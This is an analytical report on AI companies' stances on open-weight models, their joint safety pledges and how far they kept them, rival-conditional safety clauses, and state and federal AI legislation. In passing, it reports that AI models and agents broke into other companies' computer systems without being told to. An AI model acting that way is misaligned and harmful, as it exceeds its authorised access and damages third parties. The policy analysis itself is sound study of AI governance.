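The promise covered one model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights. Wang called the new model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin also noted that publishing the weights might bring little legal relief in Europe. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if it classes them as posing systemic risk, as it likely would a frontier model.

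In October Meta announced an even stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. A few days later, on 15 October, it published Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because people who download the weights can run them without the safeguards on Meta's own service. Wang cited security and performance to explain the company's approach, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

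The release came with conditions, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, summarised:

- products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse";
- a company with revenue of more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to deploy the model in products;
- users must accept a policy on permitted uses;
- the same terms cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

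Companies may use the model internally without a separate licence. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and expected Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. The revenue limit matters more than the label because other developers of open-weight models use similar limits to claim a share of what large companies earn from reselling access.

Lambert thought Muse Spark Open was most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta kept its August promise, but by then the model was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. It was also weaker than the best Chinese open models, including Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. Yet without it and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one. Muse Wonder did much better against closed competitors. Lambert found that on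 traditional benchmarks it trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and roughly matched the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

In October, then, Meta gave away a model in a market where it was behind and withheld one in a market where it was near the top. This resembles the case of Dogwood, the invented drone maker that changed sides as its market share grew. But market rank cannot explain the closed release in April, when Meta was still catching up. The company's plans probably mattered more. It was spending heavily on a laboratory meant to reach the frontier, and it now lets outside developers use its models through the Meta Model API. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument rested on the claim that selling access "isn't our business model", which is no longer clearly true.

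Safety may also have been one of Meta's reasons. Zuckerberg raised it nine months before Meta had a closed model to protect, and in October Meta published an older model with extra safety training and held back its strongest, much as a company worried about misuse would. The revenue limit looks purely commercial, though, because a small company can misuse a model as easily as a large one. The timing of the August promise also suggests a political motive, since Zuckerberg made it while asking Washington for help.

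Meta did not announce that it was leaving any coalition during these changes. Its place on the AI Alliance's list of members made it look like a steady supporter of openness from 2023 to 2026, even in the months when it offered its newest models only through its own services.

### OpenAI's smaller reversal

OpenAI, by contrast, became more open. It had published its early models, then stopped, and in 2023 it considered opening up powerful models "just not wise", as Confino reported. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, two days before the closed GPT-5. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that OpenAI offers open alternatives but concentrates on the closed systems it sells to recover the cost of building AI.

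By October 2026, OpenAI and Meta had reached much the same arrangement from opposite starting points. Each let the public download a weaker model and made its best one available only through its own service. The free model can attract developers without replacing the paid product. Having already released open weights also made it easy for OpenAI to defend them in public.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

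The release of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 prompted the letter. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which alarmed investors and led officials in Washington to discuss action against Chinese AI. The Trump administration considered sanctions on laboratories that it accused of distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports that some officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

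Companies had recent evidence that the government might intervene. Earlier that summer, according to Axios, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute about how serious a security flaw was. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought this made the signatories' concern reasonable.

Microsoft organised the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and published it on 24 July. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three biggest companies missing from the list, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were the closed developers that stood to gain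 most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270 signatories.

The letter's signatories overlapped only partly with the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded. Of the 26 companies on the Alliance's founding list, 11 signed, including IBM, Meta, AMD and Intel. Oracle and Sony did not, and neither did the Alliance itself. Little can be concluded from a missing signature, since an organisation may have been slow to act or unaware of the letter. Still, most of the companies that signed the largest public statement in favour of open models had stayed out of the first alliance formed to support them.

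### What the signatories asked for

Most of the letter is an argument for open models, and the requests take up only a few sentences. The signatories wanted policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared data sets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models";
- deal with the unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules, without restricting distillation in general.

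They also insisted that the right response to the risks of open weights "is not to prohibit" them. A Chinese model had prompted the letter, but they mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

Microsoft and its co-signatories did not explain when a restriction is premature, so they could cite the letter both for and against the same bill. Suppose Congress drafted a bill that required safety tests before release for every model above a certain capability, open or closed. One signatory could call the tests a premature restriction, because a developer whose model failed them could not publish its weights. Another could support the bill because it treated open and closed models alike. The signatories also did not say whether the US government should keep Chinese models off its computers, whether a developer should be liable for what other people do with its weights, or how restrictive a licence can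 be before a model stops counting as open.

Supporters of early regulation would find one passage harder to accept. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", not based on an assumption that closed systems are safer. Taken literally, this would rule out acting on a danger that tests suggest but nobody has yet experienced. A signatory that later backed precautionary limits on open models would have to explain the apparent inconsistency. But the same sentence endorses rigorous evaluation, so this passage also leaves signatories some room to support such limits.

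Firms whose best models are closed could sign the letter because it did not require them to publish anything. It also described a market for both open and closed models, in which customers would keep "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised models for the rest. OpenAI and Google sell frontier capability, and both already had open-weight models for other work. The passage on distillation also addressed their interests by recognising unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models as a legitimate concern.

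The two companies did have to accept some criticism by signing. The letter warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, which applies to both companies' businesses. Willison was surprised that the letter supported distillation, a technique that lets competitors learn from a closed model's answers. But these were general statements that no regulator could use against a signatory.

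Meta's later licence shows how little the letter's passage on distillation bound anyone. In July Meta endorsed distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. In October it applied its licence terms to Muse Spark Open's outputs, and Lambert thought this left it legally unclear whether developers could safely use them to make training data. A lawyer could reconcile the two positions because the letter allowed for commercial frameworks, but a start-up that had taken the letter as an assurance would probably have been disappointed.

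### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei published his answer on Monday 27 July, after OpenAI and Google had signed. He accepted much of the letter, including its call for targeted rules on distillation, but he did not accept its claims that openness favours safeguards and defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted the question settled by testing.

Anthropic's larger objection was that the debate focused on the wrong thing. Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military domination or repression. A government could do this whether or not the weights were public, and he suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models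 might well make this worse, but he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

He also proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He wanted it to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He wanted mandatory safety tests to cover capable models from every country but exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

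David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei denied this but conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition. His denial cannot settle the question, so it is more useful to examine how each of his measures would affect Anthropic.

Limits on chip sales would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Action against distillation would protect the company even more directly, since it has accused Chinese laboratories of training cheaper models on the outputs of its own. According to Axios, critics replied that distillation is a standard part of AI development and that Anthropic was in an awkward position to complain, having paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Both measures fit Anthropic's commercial interests and its stated fears equally well.

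Mandatory testing is more mixed, because Anthropic would have to test its own models too. The rule is formally neutral, but a closed developer can pass partly by filtering requests and watching for suspicious accounts, while a developer that publishes weights has to build all its safeguards into the model. The tests could therefore burden open developers more, which would make this a case of raising rivals' costs, though the extra burden might also reflect a real difference in danger. Amodei said the tests should show whether open models are riskier. He also mentioned research on making open models safer that Anthropic had helped to carry out, which would be an odd project for a company trying to drive them off the market.

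Anthropic's refusal also drew accusations that OpenAI and Google avoided by signing. If Anthropic had cared only about its revenue, it could have signed the same loosely worded text and lobbied as before. Its refusal is therefore some evidence that Amodei believes what he wrote. The evidence is not conclusive, because a reputation for caution is worth money to a company that sells to cautious customers. Axios considered this stubbornness one of the qualities that had put Anthropic ahead.

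### Who stood to gain from the letter

The table compares the main signatory companies' positions when the AI Alliance began with their positions by late 2026.

| Company | December 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Co-founded the AI Alliance; had published Llama 2 | Signed the letter; published Muse Spark Open with conditions; kept Muse Wonder closed |
| IBM | Co-founded the AI Alliance | Signed the letter; still works with the AI Alliance |
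| Microsoft | Outside the AI Alliance; large stake in OpenAI | Organised the letter; offers open-weight models on its cloud |
| Nvidia | Outside the AI Alliance | Signed and promoted the letter |
| Google | Outside the AI Alliance | Signed within days; best models closed, weaker Gemma models open |
| OpenAI | Outside the AI Alliance; thought opening powerful models unwise | Signed within days; best models closed, weaker gpt-oss models open |
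| Amazon | Cloud business outside the AI Alliance | Signed the letter; offers open-weight models on its cloud |
| Anthropic | Outside the AI Alliance; models closed | Did not sign; opposes a ban; wants mandatory testing |

The letter suited Nvidia well. Open models bring it chip sales, and government money for start-ups' computing would raise demand for its products. Nvidia would also lose sales under Amodei's first measure. The letter it signed even welcomed more competition in chips, a market Nvidia dominates, but a general statement like that costs it nothing, unlike subsidies for its competitors' chips, which would cost it a great deal.

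Microsoft's interests have shifted since 2023, when, as Lazzaro noted, it held a 49 percent stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm and so had good reason to prefer that customers pay for closed models. It still profits from OpenAI's success, but it also rents out the computers on which customers run other developers' models, and Muse Spark Open was available on its cloud from the first day. The letter's warning against becoming locked into a single provider helps Microsoft, because a customer who moves from a closed model to an open one may well stay on its cloud.

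Google and Amazon also host Meta's model, so they can earn money whether customers choose open or closed models. Google's signature is therefore less surprising than it would be if the company only developed AI. Open models could lower the price of Gemini, but businesses that run them need computers, which Google rents out.

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain by revenue, because the company depends on selling access to its models far more than Google or Microsoft does. But OpenAI may not have known whether restrictions would help or hurt it, and a firm in that position can easily sign a letter, particularly when a rival is being criticised for not signing. OpenAI first abstained and then joined within days, which fits pressure better than long-held conviction, although it had already published open weights the year before.

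OpenAI and Anthropic had similar businesses but made opposite choices, so revenue alone cannot explain either choice. Axios thought the two companies were sometimes closer in their ideas and commercial interests than their quarrels suggested, and that Anthropic was simply more willing to confront people. Amodei had called existing models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and OpenAI had never promised to publish its best models. Neither company wanted to ban open models altogether. They could still disagree about a rule for the most capable ones, such as a test that developers must pass before publishing the weights, and it is hard to tell from OpenAI's signature how it would respond to such a rule.

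## Joint safety pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on the open-weights letter, but both have signed all three main joint pledges on AI safety, as have Google and Meta. The companies made the first pledge to the White House in 2023, the second at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and the third to the White House in September 2026. None of the four has withdrawn from any of them, but the agreement looks weaker when judged by conduct, since a company can remain a signatory while doing only part of what it promised, or rewrite its own safety policy to promise less.

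### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, did the same in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
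- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- carry out research on harms to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

At first these promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House widened them to any model more powerful than the company's own best, so they also covered new models from companies well behind the frontier. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. But the White House appointed nobody to check whether they did, and the text contained no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle act against a company that deceives its customers, though it would struggle to prove that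 a company had failed at "advancing privacy".

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it within a week of making these promises, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety pledges, but it does not publish assessments of whether individual members have done so.

### How researchers graded the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

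The average score was 53 percent. The table shows the largest companies' results, their Forum membership, and whether they signed the 2026 pledge.

| Company | Score on the 2023 promises | Forum member | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes |
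| IBM | 53% | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No | No |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. The body of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that met any of the three tests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, but companies would do that anyway to sell their models.

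A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight subjects, and a firm may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores could also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers also could not tell what the companies would have done without signing.

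The six Forum members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories did better than late ones, but this is nearly the same finding, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored only 37 percent, below the average of the companies that signed in September, so signing early does not seem to explain the higher scores. Inflection is a single case, though, and had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but a simpler explanation is that they are large companies that already had safety teams and published a lot about their models.

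### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Four more signed later. The group was broader than the first and included Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The promises were also more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. But each company set its own threshold, and again there was no penalty for a breach.

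By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Even if all 12 were Seoul signatories, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, although this was the easiest pledge to check. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out at the time, and published the final version in August 2025.

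Google had a safety framework, but in August 2025 sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without full safety information. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and the politicians could do little more than criticise it publicly.

A published framework may also commit a company to very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies differed in how they defined dangerous capabilities, how often they tested for them, and how they would respond. Some would pause development, for example, while others might also delete the model's weights. The 2025 edition noted that many thresholds were only implicit because no one had a clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable.

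### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have reserved the right to do less on safety if a competitor does less. OpenAI did so in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the clause, which applies if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

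Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a stricter promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. A footnote added in October 2024 let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

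The revision of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists safety measures in two columns, one for what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It promised to follow them only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

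OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place unless a competitor behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's commits it to its strictest standard only if competitors behave well. Anthropic changed its policy before any competitor had forced it to, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A clause like OpenAI's would have given it no grounds to loosen its policy.

#### The case for such clauses

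Anthropic's argument resembles Olson's account of free riding, and the company itself calls the problem one of collective action. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build better protections while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

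A narrower argument about misuse is that if a rival's unprotected model can already help someone make a weapon, an attacker will use that model, so strict filters on another model will frustrate legitimate users and prevent little harm.

Conditional promises may also be more believable. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its competitors do may well break its word if stopping would ruin it, and everyone knows this. If four companies would each accept a strict rule as long as the other three did, they could exchange conditional promises and all adopt a standard that none would adopt alone. But this only works if they can check on one another, and most of the companies that Wang and colleagues graded had disclosed almost nothing about how they protected their model weights.

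#### The case against

OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's conduct justifies loosening its own safeguards, and no outside body has to agree. It must first "rigorously confirm" the rival's failings, but a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to find the evidence convincing.

Such clauses can also lead careful companies to weaken their safeguards because of the least careful one. Suppose an inspector could grade safeguards out of ten. OpenAI and another company with the same clause both require an 8, and a third developer, which has promised nothing, releases an equally dangerous model with a 3. If the first two judge that lowering their safeguards would add little to the overall risk, both may drop to a 4. OpenAI's conditions do prevent a race to the bottom between the two, since neither can cite the other as a reason to go lower. But both have halved their grades without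 breaking a promise.

The argument about misuse also doesn't extend to accidents. If a model breaks into other companies' computers without being told to, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026, the harm adds to whatever a rival's model has done, and the rival's carelessness makes the accident no less likely or serious.

These clauses seem to conflict with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments include no exception for competitors' actions. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they set the thresholds and may therefore change them, but then the promise binds them only as long as they choose.

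Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources. By July, it covered models that could replace the scarce expertise of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, which seems a harder test to meet. The same revision made the threshold stricter in one way, by covering weapons that could do about as much damage as Covid-19, whereas the February version required far more damage. A lawmaker who checked only whether Anthropic still had a safety policy would miss both changes.

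### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have had much longer to study a similar pledge by American chemical companies. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents, transport and other subjects. They reported on their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

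King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, using the emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. After adjusting for each plant's size and industry, they found that members had not improved faster than non-members and had probably improved more slowly. They concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

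Later studies of the programme were mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But a companion paper by the same economists found that taking part cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The data covered 1988 to 2001, before the association required members to pay for outside audits. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company and embarrassing for its whole industry, whereas steady emissions attract little attention. If so, AI companies may keep their promises best where a failure would be sudden and public.

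The evidence on audits comes mainly from another scheme, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, companies must pass regular inspections by outside auditors, and they can lose the certificate. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American plants cut their emissions more, and complied better with clean-air law, than plants without a certificate. They tried to correct for the fact that well-run plants were probably more likely to apply, although no statistical method can do this perfectly.

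Government inspectors also seem to affect whether companies keep their pledges. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves. The plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

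### The White House accord of September 2026

The third AI pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did include outside auditors. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) They met while the government faced criticism over AI agents that had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

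*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg. He had discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the meeting and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign. A missing signature on a page written within days is weak evidence of disagreement. Still, only four of the Forum's six members signed.

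The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- safeguards that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, as Mascellino reported, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Basu reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called that month for slower AI development, described the accord as "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as finished.

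The pledges got deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company has to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safeguards. By 31 January 2027 it has to have minimum internal standards for those safeguards. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines improve on the 2023 promises because anyone can see whether a company has met most of them. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

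The auditors will also have less power than those who inspect plants for ISO 14001. Each AI company chooses its own auditor and writes the minimum standards for its safeguards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard. The companies have not settled how independent an auditor should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. Anthropic went into the most detail on independence and suggested assigning assessors at random. Google wanted annual audits that would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. OpenAI wanted every state law on AI safety to require independent audits.

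Meta's statement, an essay by Zuckerberg, did not mention outside audits, although he was the chief author of an accord that includes them. He may have changed his mind, or he may object less to an auditor that Meta hires than to one that a government appoints. The first audits should help to show which explanation is right if Meta publishes its auditor's findings, but none of the accord's reported terms requires it to.

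## Agreement and division among AI companies over particular laws

In September 2026 the six signatories of the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors. That same month Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts bill that would require outside evaluators by law. All three companies had said for years that governments should regulate AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models. But the companies have often split once a bill specified what developers must do, who would check, and what would happen if they failed to comply.

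### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

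OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such models instead. Anthropic asked for changes, particularly to a clause that let the state act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the bill, according to *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a survey of the companies' public positions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure.

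*California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* notes that Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the liability for harm that companies had disliked. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of dangers. Legislators weakened it further before the final vote. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep private their risk assessments of models used only internally. They also barred cities and counties from setting their own rules for frontier models. A company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a company of that size comply.

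Anthropic supported California's SB 53. OpenAI opposed it and asked the governor to treat companies that had joined the European Union's code of practice as compliant. Two trade associations opposed the bill outright, and three others, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction with room for improvement once it had passed. After Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government.

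Matsui (2025), a letter by a member of Congress from California, used these statements as evidence that leading AI companies agreed with the law's approach. But companies risk little by praising a bill that has already passed, and the letter does not mention that OpenAI had argued against the same text weeks earlier.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. That July, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign the code get an accepted way to show that they obey the Act, while those that don't must still persuade regulators in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

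Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, though Google warned that European rules could slow the continent's use of AI. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach.

The signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than they look, because the companies had to meet the Act's requirements whether or not they signed. Meta's refusal may be stronger evidence, since it gave up the simpler way of dealing with regulators. xAI's choice is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, as he accepted safety duties both times. But agreeing to these duties was easier than carrying them out, and xAI finished its own safety framework months late.

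### A single national rule

Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has drawn the widest support of any aim that AI companies have pursued in Washington. In March 2025 several of them sent proposals to the Trump administration. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI asked for relief from the more than 700 AI bills then before state legislatures but did not want a federal law to replace them, though it had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Google also wanted Washington to override state laws and to rely on existing regulations. Meta supported preemption too.

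Republicans in the House of Representatives then put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In November, House leaders considered attaching a ban to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025), but that attempt also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the companies still needed Congress to act.

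CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supports federal preemption of state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that about $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The number of laws is better evidence of a burden than the savings figure, though many of the 131 probably have little to do with frontier models.

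In 2026 the argument moved from whether to override state AI laws to what the companies would accept in return. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six days later Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law addressing catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthropic wanted that law to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. A Senate draft in September came closer to these terms. It would have overridden state laws, but also imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop a release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

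The House draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws survive.

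Under a federal ceiling, Massachusetts could not enforce its proposed evaluations, because they add an obligation on a subject the Act covers. Under a federal floor it could, but companies would still face different rules in different states. CCIA and Anthropic can both say they want a national standard, but CCIA's main complaint is about differing state rules, which a floor would leave in place, while Anthropic's main condition is that the federal rule be strict. By the end of November Congress had passed neither version, and the next House will have a Democratic majority.

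### Illinois and Massachusetts: who judges the danger

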